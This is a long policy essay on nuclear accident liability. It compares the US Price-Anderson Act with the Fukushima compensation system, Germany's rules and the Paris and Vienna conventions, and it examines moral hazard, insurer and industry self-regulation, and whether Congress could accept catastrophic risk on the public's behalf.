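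Some estimates for Fukushima are much larger, partly because they include the cost of cleaning up the plant. NIRS cites a Japan Center for Economic Research estimate of up to $742 billion, most of it for dismantling the reactors and dealing with contaminated water. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, points out that even the Japanese government's lower estimate is more than 15 times the American insurance pool. But the Price-Anderson fund doesn't cover cleanup of the damaged plant, so the $86 billion in compensation is the fairer figure to compare with it.

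### What the courts decided about the state and the executives

TEPCO's duty to pay did not depend on fault, so most claimants settled with the company directly. Some sued for more. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld an order for TEPCO to pay 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people in three class actions, an average of about 380,000 yen ($3,290) each. This was the first final ruling of its kind, according to The Sun's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*.

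Many plaintiffs also sued the state, arguing that its regulators should have made TEPCO prepare for a large tsunami. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, because the accident might well have happened even if the regulators had acted. In January 2026 it dismissed the appeals in nine class actions that evacuees had brought against the state and TEPCO. Lower courts have followed the 2022 decision. On September 2, 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people who had evacuated but found the state not liable, as Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported.

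So the government owes the victims no damages for wrongdoing. It has still advanced nearly all the money they have received, because the Diet chose to keep TEPCO solvent.

TEPCO's shareholders tried to make individual managers pay. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, or $95 billion. Reuters reported that the court found they could have prevented the disaster if they had taken due care. The four could have paid only a tiny part of that sum, and any payment would have gone to TEPCO instead of directly to the victims. On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, holding that the executives could not reasonably have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one that struck.

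### What the missing ceiling changed

TEPCO's liability for the accident was unlimited, but the company could not cover the cost alone. The government raised the money by borrowing and pays the interest, while electricity customers, TEPCO, other utilities and taxpayers are covering the cost over several decades. At 1 percent, interest on the full 11.55 trillion yen of grants would be about 116 billion yen a year, though repayments reduce the amount outstanding.

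TEPCO's shareholders and lenders also lost less than they would have in a bankruptcy. The old shareholders kept their shares, though these were worth far less, and bondholders avoided possible losses.

But having no liability limit did change the victims' legal position. A person with a valid claim could demand the whole amount from TEPCO, even after total claims had passed 10 trillion yen. Under Price-Anderson, once claims exceed the limit, the court divides the available money and Congress decides whether to add more. The Japanese government had to find the money, but it was helping a company pay an existing debt, so it never had to decide what share of the victims' losses to cover.

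It also changed who controlled the company. Since TEPCO owed more than it could pay, the government could attach conditions to its help. In 2012 the compensation body bought 1 trillion yen of new TEPCO shares and gained just over half of the voting rights, which effectively nationalized the company. An American utility whose liability stopped at the limit might not need such a rescue to pay the victims, although losing the plant could still ruin it.

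The American system would have provided more money from the industry without new legislation than Japan's did. For an accident with $86 billion of public damage, the $16.3 billion limit would cover about 19 percent. If a court treated the three meltdowns as separate incidents, the Congressional Research Service's figure of $47.8 billion would cover about 56 percent. Japan has unlimited liability, but the security it required in advance covered less than 2 percent.

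### Germany and the international conventions

Germany combined unlimited liability with a larger guarantee than Japan had required. From 2002 a nuclear operator had to show that it could provide 2.5 billion euros after an accident. Insurers covered about a tenth of this, and the large utilities that owned the plants agreed to provide the rest for one another. No major accident had tested the arrangement by the time Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023.

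The German guarantee was still far less than the $16.3 billion that American owners must provide, and a Fukushima-sized accident would have exhausted it almost at once. The German government would then have had to choose, much as Japan's did, between rescuing the operator and leaving victims with claims the operator could not pay.

Many other countries follow one of two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960, which mostly covers western Europe, or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide. Both make the operator alone liable without proof of fault, require it to hold insurance or other security, and generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Both also allow countries to cap the operator's liability. Victims, especially those across a border, can therefore more easily tell whom to sue and where, but the money may not cover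 their losses.

A revision of the Paris Convention that took effect in January 2022 raised the minimum liability for a power plant to 700 million euros. Members of a linked treaty, the Brussels Supplementary Convention, add public money. The country where the accident happened brings the total to as much as 1.2 billion euros, and all the members together bring it to 1.5 billion. That 1.5 billion would cover less than 2 percent of a loss of 80 billion euros.

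| System | Ceiling on the operator's liability | Money arranged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $16.3 billion | The same amount, mostly in premiums that owners pay after an accident |
| Japan | None | 120 billion yen for a large plant in 2011 |
| Germany, until 2023 | None | 2.5 billion euros |
| Revised Paris and Brussels conventions | At least 700 million euros if a country sets one | 700 million euros from the operator, and public money up to 1.5 billion in total |

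The United States and Japan both belong to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which took effect in 2015 and allows members to have liability systems with or without a ceiling. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress decided in 2007 that suppliers of nuclear equipment and services, not taxpayers, would pay what the United States owes under the treaty after an accident. The Department of Energy was still working out the formula in 2025, and suppliers were worried about how it would divide the cost.

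The conventions let neighboring countries set different ceilings. France limits an operator's liability to 700 million euros, while Germany had no limit, so before 2023 the claims of people living near their border depended on which country's reactor failed. If an accident in France had exhausted the operator's share and the public funds, both German and French victims would have had to rely on the French government for any further compensation.

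## Whether limited liability and insurers' inspections keep operators careful

A reactor owner has less reason to prevent a severe accident if it will never pay for most of the damage. A liability limit can put an owner in that position, but so can a shortage of money, as TEPCO's case showed. The Price-Anderson Act's effect on safety therefore depends on how much it changes what an owner stands to lose, and on whether regulators, insurers and other owners make up for the weaker incentive.

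### The model of a judgment-proof firm

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard model of a judgment-proof firm in 1986. With a liability limit added to the model, the firm buys a precaution only if

$$c < \Delta p \times \min(D, A, L),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the precaution, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of an accident, $D$ is the damage, $A$ is what the firm owns and $L$ is the limit. Society gains whenever $c$ is less than $\Delta p \times D$.

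Suppose a $20 million safety measure would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance, over a plant's remaining life, of an accident that does $100 billion of damage (the figures are invented). The measure would reduce society's expected loss by $100 million, five times its cost. But if the owner can lose only $10 billion, the measure would reduce the owner's own expected loss by only $10 million, so the owner saves money by not adopting it.

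Later research has complicated this account, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews much of this research. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup, so he has an interest in finding that insurance improves safety, though he says the company did not fund the paper.

A bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its present assets. If those profits were worth another $5 billion to the owner in the example, the measure would save it $15 million, which is still too little. According to a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, the prospect of losing future profits can make a firm very careful when accidents are the main threat to its survival, but when poor profits are the main threat, the firm spends even less on safety than the basic model predicts. A reactor that barely covers its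 costs may therefore be more worrying than the size of its owner suggests.

Limited assets can also make precautions slightly cheaper for the owner, because it would lose the money spent on them anyway if an accident bankrupted it. Trout cites Shavell's reply that this matters little for rare accidents. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the discount is at most 0.1 percent.

### When the liability limit makes the problem worse

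The limit doesn't reduce what a court could collect from an owner who has less money than the limit. The table shows what the $20 million measure would save owners of different sizes if they had to pay damages themselves, with and without the 2025 limit.

| Owner's assets | Expected saving with no limit | Expected saving with a $16.3 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
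| $50 billion | $50 million | $16.3 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $16.3 million |

The two richer owners would buy the measure if there were no limit, but with the limit they would not. The original $560 million limit would have affected many more companies. It would have cut the expected saving of an owner with $2 billion in assets from $2 million to $560,000.

Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that a liability limit need not weaken a company's incentive to be careful if the limit is well above what the company could pay and the law requires insurance. This is right about the limit itself, but it leaves out how the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of damages below the limit, which matters more for most owners.

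The site's insurer and the owners of the other reactors pay nearly all of that bill. Suppose that the owner in the example has one reactor, which accounts for half of its $10 billion in assets. After a $100 billion accident, the losses would fall as follows:

| Who bears the loss | Loss after the accident | Expected saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, through the loss of its plant | $5 billion | $5 million |
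| The owner, through its retrospective premium | $0.17 billion | $0.17 million |
| The site's liability insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion | $15.6 million |
| The public, above the limit | $83.7 billion | $83.7 million |

With unlimited liability and no insurance, the owner would lose all $10 billion. Under the Act it loses about $5.2 billion, so its incentive to buy the measure falls by almost half, even though the liability limit is higher than the owner's total assets. Most of this reduction comes from sharing the cost with other owners. Economists call this effect moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Cohen (1979) analyzed the Act in these terms as one case of federal disaster relief.

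The shared fund makes this worse by charging the owner of a badly run reactor the same retrospective premium as the owner of a well-run one, so operating a reactor carefully does not lower the premium.

Corporate structure can weaken the incentive further. Some nuclear plants belong to subsidiaries that own little else. A severe accident would destroy most of such a subsidiary's value, so victims could collect little from it, with or without a liability limit. The parent company would lose its investment in the plant but might keep its other assets.

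The Act removes more liability from suppliers than from operators. Because of channeling, even a reactor designer with $100 billion in assets does not have to fear accident claims from the public, though it still has to satisfy its customers and the regulator.

### What licensing and the loss of the plant can do

Federal licensing does not depend on how much money an owner has. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require a $20 million measure because it protects the public, and can shut down a plant whose owner refuses.

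A regulator can only write rules for dangers it knows about, but liability, when it works, gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. The Three Mile Island reactor had a federal license when part of its core melted, so a license alone was not enough to prevent a serious accident.

The owner also has a large investment to protect. An accident that melts the core destroys the plant, and the liability limit does not reduce that loss. In the example, the possible loss of the plant provides nearly all of the owner's remaining incentive to be careful. But property insurance pays back part of the plant's value, which weakens that incentive further unless the insurer checks the owner's work.

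Fear of losing the plant gives an owner a reason to prevent a meltdown, but little reason to limit how much radioactive material escapes afterward, because the plant is lost either way. Suppose a filter would cut the public's damage from $100 billion to $20 billion without making a meltdown less likely. It would be worth almost nothing to the owner, whose retrospective premium would be the same with or without it. The value of the plant also doesn't depend on how many people live downwind. The public relies mostly on the regulator for precautions that limit the harm a meltdown does.

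### Insurers' inspections and prices

The insurance pool covers claims from the public. A separate company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures the plants. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, the utilities. According to American Nuclear Insurers, NEIL also reinsures a significant part of the pool's coverage, so some of the money behind the first $500 million comes from the utilities.

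Trout, drawing largely on John Gudgel's 2022 dissertation on nuclear insurance, reports that the pool keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and regularly sends them to inspect plants. After an inspection, the engineers give the site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its basic premium. They also send the owner their report and recommendations.

The insurer's ratings seem to reflect how well plants are run. They correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports on the same plants and with a safety index that the industry's own inspection body normally keeps private.

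Trout explains this effort partly by the pool's monopoly. An insurer with competitors may hesitate to pay for safety work, because a rival can then offer the safer customer a lower price. The pool is the only seller of the liability coverage its customers are required to buy. It also has few customers, each with a large policy, so it can afford to examine each one closely.

But premiums are too small for a discount to pay for major precautions. If the $20 million measure cut the average premium for a one-reactor site by a quarter, the owner would save about $275,000 a year, or $11 million over forty years before interest. A surcharge can also embarrass plant managers or alert a board of directors to a problem, and these effects may matter more than the money.

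The policy limit also gives the pool no financial reason to make a very large accident smaller, though it still has good reason to prevent accidents. The pool pays at most $500 million for a site, whether an accident does $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect the insurers from truly catastrophic losses, and that the pool's maximum coverage has not grown substantially since 1957, adjusted for inflation. He concludes that insurers appear to price successfully "what nuclear risk they bear," but in a $100 billion accident they would bear half of 1 percent of the public's losses.

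His evidence for successful pricing is that nuclear insurance has been profitable and that insurers have kept more of the risk over time, passing less of it to reinsurers. The profits are the weaker evidence, because the pool could charge too little for decades and still make money. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the whole policy, such an accident would happen about once every 105 years on average across 95 reactors.

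Trout also relies on *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study estimated from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious reactor accident in every 400 reactor-years, compared with the Rasmussen Report's estimate of one in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual events for the commission showed that the insurers were more accurate.

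If so, the insurers judged the likelihood of a serious accident better than the government's experts did. But insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so a high premium may reflect doubt as well as a belief that accidents are common. Dubin and Rothwell's mistake about insurance contracts also shows how easily this kind of calculation can go wrong. And the 1981 study appeared more than two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers may have set the premiums it used in response to that meltdown rather than predicting it.

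### Owners who watch one another

In the example, the largest private saving from the $20 million measure goes to the owners of the other 94 reactors, who would avoid $15.6 million in expected premiums. If all the owners and the insurer were one company, it would save about $21.3 million, counting the plant, and would pay for the measure. But an outside owner with one reactor would save only about $166,000, too little to justify inspecting someone else's plant, and would prefer that another owner do it. A shared inspection body solves this problem by dividing the cost.

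The shared fund dates from 1975, but reactor owners did not set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) until after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout thinks that payments due only after an accident did little to make owners act in advance. The original maximum of $5 million per reactor may also have been too small to motivate them. Today a company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

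The main study of what happened next is *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1996 book by Joseph Rees. Its title describes how the owners saw their position after the accident. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each company's future depended on the least careful operator. This threat was larger than the retrospective premium and did not depend on the Price-Anderson Act.

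INPO inspects plants, grades them, collects good practices and recommends changes. It works mostly through peer pressure, since executives dislike having a worse report than their competitors. A utility must belong to INPO to be insured by NEIL, which uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

Rees describes a case in which a utility's managers did not act on INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This is the clearest evidence that the owners' organization could discipline a member, but private criticism had failed, and INPO needed help from a regulator with the power to close the plant. In a 1997 article, Neil Gunningham and Rees argued that the industry's self-regulation depended on a constant threat of stricter government regulation.

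A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. They settled abruptly under pressure from other reactor owners, according to a 1983 Washington Post article by Susan Stranahan that Trout cites. The other owners wanted to protect the industry from bad publicity, but a full trial might have taught them and the public more about what had gone wrong.

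### The safety record since Three Mile Island

Several writers credit these private arrangements with improvements. Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, include INPO's "comprehensive monitoring" among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. Trout considers the industry an unusually effective example of self-regulation. He also notes that the insurance pool covered Three Mile Island before the accident, and takes this as a sign that mutuals such as NEIL may prevent losses better than insurers with outside shareholders.

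The inspections, surcharges, membership rule and removal of the two executives are documented. The claim that they prevented accidents is an inference, and the comparison between insurers is weak. NEIL and INPO were only some of the changes after 1979. The regulator also became stricter, and utilities changed how they trained their operators and managers.

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that insurance premiums are related to measures of plant safety. This could be because premiums make owners more careful, or because insurers recognize which plants are already safe and charge them less. The second explanation would show that inspectors are competent, but the Act's effect on safety depends on the first.

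No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, a span of about 4,500 reactor-years (roughly 100 reactors running for 45 years). The table shows how likely this record would be if the chance of a meltdown had stayed the same throughout.

| Yearly chance of a meltdown per reactor | Chance of no meltdown in 4,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 0.001 percent |
| 1 in 5,000 | 41 percent |
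| 1 in 20,000 | 80 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96 percent |

The record is almost impossible to reconcile with the insurers' old figure of 1 in 400. If that figure was right around 1980, reactors have become much safer. But we cannot tell from the record whether the chance is now 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the expected cost of accidents would be twenty times higher at the first figure than at the second.

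It also cannot separate the effect of insurance from that of licensing or peer pressure, because every large American reactor has the same liability insurer and the same regulator. Researchers can more easily measure the effect of insurance on oil and gas wells and storage tanks, because there are thousands of them and enough leak to allow comparison. Trout cites research on oil spills and leaking storage tanks in which insurance seems to have reduced severe pollution, and a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling in which an insurance requirement improved the behavior of companies that could otherwise have escaped their debts through bankruptcy.

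## Whether limiting liability means accepting the risk for the public

A government regulating a dangerous activity has to decide whether to permit it, whether the danger that remains after safety measures is tolerable, and who pays if someone gets hurt. When a city allows fireworks displays, for example, the council passes an ordinance, the fire marshal approves each site and decides how far back the crowd should stand, and an insurance rule determines only who compensates a burned spectator.

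For nuclear power, Congress and the regulator divided these decisions:

| Decision | Who made it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Permit private reactors | Congress | The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| Judge the residual risk tolerable | The AEC, then from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | A license for each plant, and general safety goals from 1986 |
| Assign the losses | Congress | The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its renewals |

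Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because it expected companies to build few reactors under the 1954 law without it. So although the Act was only about money on this division, when Congress decided how to handle losses, it was also partly deciding whether the danger would exist.

### What the regulator counts as safe enough

The Atomic Energy Act requires the regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the phrase, and the NRC has never turned it into a number. The agency generally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the regulations. If an existing plant needs a change to reach that level, the owner must make the change regardless of cost. Before requiring a change that would make an adequate plant safer still, the NRC usually has to show that the improvement is substantial and worth the money.

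Adequate protection allows some risk. In a statement on plant safety, the NRC acknowledged "some potential for accidents that can have large public consequences" and said it aimed to avoid "undue" risk. For decades it did not define how much risk was undue. Cohen studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and plant costs. She attributed this to the regulator's inability to resolve questions of acceptable social risk.

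The agency tried to answer those questions with safety goals. According to the NRC's history of them, it issued a first version in 1983 and the final one in 1986. The two numerical goals are:

- For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the average risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other causes of cancer.

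If ordinary accidents kill about 5 in every 10,000 people a year, and cancer kills about 20, the goals come to

$$0.001 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.001 \times \frac{20}{10{,}000} = \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

a year. With 100,000 people living within ten miles, the cancer goal would allow an average of one death every five years.

Because the goals are averages, a rare disaster can meet them. An accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year that eventually killed 20,000 of those 100,000 people through cancer would also average one death every five years. In 1986 the NRC proposed a further guideline that would exclude such an accident by limiting the chance of any large release to less than 1 in a million per reactor per year, but only for its staff to examine.

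The NRC says that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation," although it influenced the analyses that determine whether improvements to existing plants are worth their cost. Its goals also leave out environmental damage. Fukushima would hardly count against the early-death goal because it caused no early deaths from radiation, yet compensation there has reached about $86 billion. The NRC has therefore quantified the tolerable risk of death near a plant, but not the tolerable chance of an accident that empties a region for years. Such an evacuation could account for much of the loss above the liability limit.

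### The case that Congress accepted the risk

When Congress voted in 1957, it had an official study of a reactor accident that could kill thousands of people, and industry witnesses had told it that companies would not go ahead without liability protection. A member who believed both and voted for the Act was voting for reactors that could cause such an accident. Supporters of later renewals also argued that companies needed the protection. NIRS quotes Vice President Dick Cheney as saying in 2001 that, without an extension to new reactors, "Nobody's going to invest in nuclear power."

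Harold Green, a law professor who had helped draft the 1954 law as an AEC attorney, gave the fullest early version of this argument. In *Nuclear Power*, Green (1973) wrote that Congress considered the technology so important that it forced development faster than the market would allow. He argued that the public had to accept the hazard much as it has to pay taxes, but that it was "compelled to bear this risk" even though the industry would not. He proposed that companies pay $25 million of a large loss themselves, either just above their private insurance or just above the $560 million limit. He thought they should readily agree, since they had spent twenty years calling such an accident extremely unlikely.

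The comment *Accidents and Bookies* also called it puzzling that an industry that described the risk as infinitesimal needed a limit on its liability. The two positions can be consistent, since a company may reasonably refuse a tiny chance of bankruptcy. But nobody asked the neighbors, who could also reasonably refuse a tiny chance of losing their homes or lives.

Green also argued that the availability of insurance was probably the best objective index of how much risk society accepts. Insurers usually raise their coverage gradually as they gain experience, which slows the spread of a dangerous technology. Before nuclear power, about $15 million in coverage had been enough for most American industries. The $560 million arrangement was about 37 times that, and the worst property damage in the Brookhaven study was more than ten times the $560 million. On this view, the limited availability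 of private insurance was a warning about the risk, and Congress overrode it.

However, insurance is a poor guide to which risks society accepts. Insurers covered asbestos manufacturers for decades, but that did not make the deaths acceptable. They may also refuse a risk because they have too little capital or experience, even if most people would think the benefits worth it. Their refusal in 1957 shows that nobody could price the danger with confidence, which was a reason for caution but not proof that the danger was too great.

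Green himself gave a reason to doubt that reactors depended on the Act. Some of the companies that demanded protection had taken other extremely hazardous government work with little hesitation and without comparable protection. He was sure the manufacturers would have been eager to sell the same reactor equipment to the AEC. Congress may therefore have been wrong about what would happen without the law. It would still have accepted the risk, because it thought it was choosing to have private reactors despite the danger.

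Daniel Meek's 1978 article in the *Stanford Law Review* was another long critique, and its subtitle, "Promotion over Public Protection," summarized his complaint. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* lists it with Green's article among the best writings on the law.

### The case that Congress only assigned the losses

A decision to accept a risk normally includes some limit on its size. The Price-Anderson Act sets no maximum for the probability of an accident or the number of deaths. A reactor with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of melting down would have the same liability limit as one with a 1 in a million chance, but the regulator could refuse to license the more dangerous one.

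Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy insisted on this separation in 1974, when the House tried to make renewal of the Act wait for the Rasmussen safety study. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), a file of advice to President Ford, includes the committee's response that the study concerned the probabilities and consequences of accidents, not insurance, and was relevant to the Act only as a possible guide to how much protection the public needed. Supporters of the condition disagreed because they thought the study examined the reasons for having the law at all, and twenty senators wanted independent parties to evaluate the study before Congress acted.

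Paying for harm does not authorize it. Workers' compensation pays a miner who loses a hand, but the mine owner must still follow safety rules. Bankruptcy law limits what victims can collect from the owner of a burst dam, but the legislature did not accept the risk of the flood by passing that law.

These examples are weaker than they look because Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act partly to bring private reactors into existence. Legislatures did not pass workers' compensation laws to get mines opened, and bankruptcy law does not exist to get dams built. Congress also could not leave the whole decision to the regulator because, as Green pointed out, the AEC assumed that nuclear plants should exist. The agency could judge whether a particular plant was safe enough, but it was not going to question whether the country should have a technology that might destroy a whole region's livelihoods.

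Congress first allowed private reactors in 1954 without settling that question or openly confronting the worst possible accident. Green recalled a tacit understanding among those working on the 1954 bill that they would not raise the liability problem, because public alarm might keep the bill from passing. The problem was mentioned only once in the whole published record. The Joint Committee did not hold public hearings on indemnity until May 1956.

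Congress is probably best described as accepting that there would be a risk of catastrophe and leaving its size to the regulator. A member could vote for the Act sincerely believing that the AEC would keep accidents extremely unlikely, but was still choosing to have reactors near cities before anyone could say how unlikely an accident was.

### Whether Congress could accept it for other people

Even if Congress meant to accept the risk for the public, it may not have had the moral authority to do so. The simplest objection is that a reactor's neighbors did not consent to the danger. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would benefit the community. Green, in *The Law of Reactor Safety*, was most concerned about members of the public who had "not voluntarily assumed the risk" of working near a reactor. An employee at the plant can ask for higher wages or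 take another job, but a neighbor has to give up a home to avoid a danger that someone else introduced.

The liability limit also raises the due process objection that a government should not take something important from people without treating them fairly. Someone whose house becomes uninhabitable may have a valid claim and still collect only part of it because the accident harmed too many other people. The victim did nothing wrong, and no judge weighed that person's interests against the benefits of the plant. The Supreme Court's ruling that the arrangement is constitutional does not settle whether it is fair.

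Consent also has to be informed. In *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011), Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, criticizes the claim, made by many experts and the World Nuclear Association, that core melts are rare. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and the three best-known accidents had melted or destroyed five reactor cores. That is one core for every 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident for every 4,800 if the three Fukushima reactors count as a single accident. Both rates are well above the Rasmussen Report's 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They combine very different designs and regulators, so they are not good estimates for an American plant today, but they show why people who agreed to a rare danger might feel misled.

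Money is also a poor substitute for consent when people die. Compensation can replace a family's house, but a person killed by radiation can't collect it, and an award to relatives pays for their own losses. Removing the liability limit would not solve this problem. Even a generous compensation fund therefore cannot justify the deaths in advance. The justification has to come from the plant's benefits and the effort to prevent an accident.

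Some people at risk cannot vote in American elections. The Fermi plant near Detroit stands on Lake Erie, less than twenty miles from Ontario. The Act covers harm abroad from an accident in the United States, so Canadians could claim against the same fund as Americans. But they would have no representative in Congress to ask for more money if the fund ran out.

Later generations have even less say. Someone born in 2040 may live near a reactor whose liability limit Congress extended in 2024. If land is contaminated with cesium-137, the contamination takes thirty years to fall by half. Green noted in 1973 that radiation could also cause genetic harm that appeared only in later generations, and that American courts offered no adequate claim for it. Later studies of the children of atomic bomb survivors have not found a clear increase in inherited disease, so this danger now looks smaller than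 it did then, but contaminated land remains a serious problem.

### Representative government and the alternatives

The main reply is that representative government could not work if every risk needed the consent of every person who faced it. Legislatures set speed limits, approve airports and declare wars without such consent. A rule of unanimous consent would let one household stop a hospital because its ambulances might hit someone. On this view, citizens consent to a fair procedure for making decisions, and they can vote out representatives who choose badly.

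This reply works best when a risk falls on roughly the people who benefit from it. Green's comparison with taxes shows where it weakens. A tax takes a known amount under a general rule, while a reactor accident could take everything from people in one county and nothing from electricity customers a hundred miles away. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) points out that Americans collectively bear the risk whether or not they get the benefits. That is true of the financial risk, but people living near a reactor bear most of the physical danger, and members of Congress from elsewhere could easily outvote their representatives.

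Refusing nuclear power also puts people in danger. Suppose that a coal plant's smoke kills 20 people a year, and that a reactor producing the same amount of electricity has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 3,400 (the figures for both plants are invented, except that 3,400 is the worst death toll in the Brookhaven study). The reactor's expected toll is

$$\frac{3{,}400}{100{,}000} = 0.034 \text{ deaths a year},$$

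about one six-hundredth of the coal plant's. Even if the accident were a hundred times as likely, the reactor would kill fewer people on average. People downwind of the coal plant did not consent to its smoke either, and greenhouse gases from coal harm foreigners and later generations who had no vote. A legislature has to impose some risk whichever source of power it chooses.

This is a strong argument for nuclear power but a weaker one for the decision of 1957. Congress could have chosen to build government reactors at isolated sites, as Holifield urged at the time and Green later suggested. That policy would have delayed private plants but exposed far fewer people to a new and poorly understood danger. By 1972 there were 28 operable plants and another 112 under construction or on order, and Green conceded that it was too late to go back.

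### Five tests for accepting a risk on the public's behalf

The objections do not show that a legislature can never accept a catastrophic risk for other people. They suggest five conditions that it should meet if it does:

- Informed decision: legislators and the public know how bad an accident could be and how uncertain its probability is.
- Authority over those exposed: the people at risk have a voice in choosing the legislature, or some other protection if they do not.
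- A real chance to refuse or revoke: people can reject the activity before it starts, and can withdraw permission later without having to wait for a disaster.
- Provision for victims: money reaches people who are hurt, including those whose illness appears late.
- An independent check on safety: someone who does not gain from the activity can stop it if it becomes too dangerous.

Congress was only partly informed. In 1957 the Brookhaven study gave it a frank account of the worst accident and acknowledged that nobody knew the probability. But officials repeatedly withheld estimates from the public. At a hearing in 1956, Senator Anderson and an insurance representative, Charles Haugh, discussed a secret estimate both had seen. Anderson said it put the damage at $5 billion and was "a composite of a hundred guesses," and complained that nobody would put the basis for it on the record. In 1964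 an AEC commissioner, John Palfrey, declined to guess at the results of the updated Brookhaven study, calling it "a ticklish subject." The AEC did not release the working papers for years.

In the 1974 debate, the Joint Committee told the Senate that the technical detail in the Rasmussen study was "beyond the ken of the layman" and not essential to Congress's decision. Rasmussen had testified that $560 million would cover every combination of circumstances that could reasonably be considered credible. The study's final report, a year later, included an accident with $14 billion in property damage. He could defend his testimony by saying that an accident with a chance of 1 in a billion per year was not credible, but a senator who heard only the testimony would not have known that it depended on excluding such an accident.

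Congress has a much stronger claim to authority, at least over American adults, because they elected its members and it has the constitutional power to regulate the industry. Its claim is weaker over foreigners and later generations, whose only protection is that American legislators may care about them. Giving Canadians access to the fund partly answers this objection, since they have the same claims as Americans after an accident, but they still can't influence how likely an accident is.

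The public has had limited chances to refuse the risk. In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, one of many such campaigns across the country. Reason's *The Nuclear Power Issue* describes how the measure would have restricted the output of existing plants unless Congress repealed the Price-Anderson Act. Voters rejected it by about two to one. This is the closest the public has come to consenting directly to the Act, although the measure combined the liability limit with other restrictions and only one state voted. A state can also block new plants for economic reasons, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1983, but not because it considers them unsafe.

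The public had the most power to refuse permission for nuclear plants before the first ones opened, when it knew least about them. Permission is much harder to withdraw once a plant exists. Existing plants keep their protection if the law lapses, and the early licenses typically lasted forty years. Congress could pass a new law to remove or raise the liability limit, but owners would say they had invested billions of dollars relying on the old one.

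The provision for victims is the Act's best feature. No other American industry has arranged so much money in advance, and people can receive living expenses within days of an accident. But later compensation can be slow. According to *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, four years after Three Mile Island only about $2.3 million of the settlement had reached people with losses, while the lawyers who arranged it had received more than $2.5 million. Victims of a much larger accident would also depend on Congress for any compensation above the limit, and people with cancer might never be able to prove what caused it.

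Safety regulation was weakest at the start, because the AEC both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress divided the agency in 1974 and gave licensing to the NRC, whose five commissioners serve fixed terms and must include members of both parties. This was an improvement, but an independent agency may still fail to enforce its own rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which has campaigned on reactor safety since the 1970s, says it asked the NRC to enforce existing standards far more often than to raise them. It cites the fire protection rules the NRC adopted in 1981, which nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met when UCS wrote.

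### A limit until 2065 and a changing regulator

Congress extended the liability limit in March 2024 for more than forty years, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was supposed to keep accidents unlikely, began to shrink the next year. In 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that more than 400 people had left the agency since President Trump took office in January 2025. The losses were particularly heavy among veteran staff and in the teams responsible for reactor and nuclear materials safety. The agency hired nearly 60 people in the Trump administration's first year, compared with nearly 350 in the Biden administration's last.

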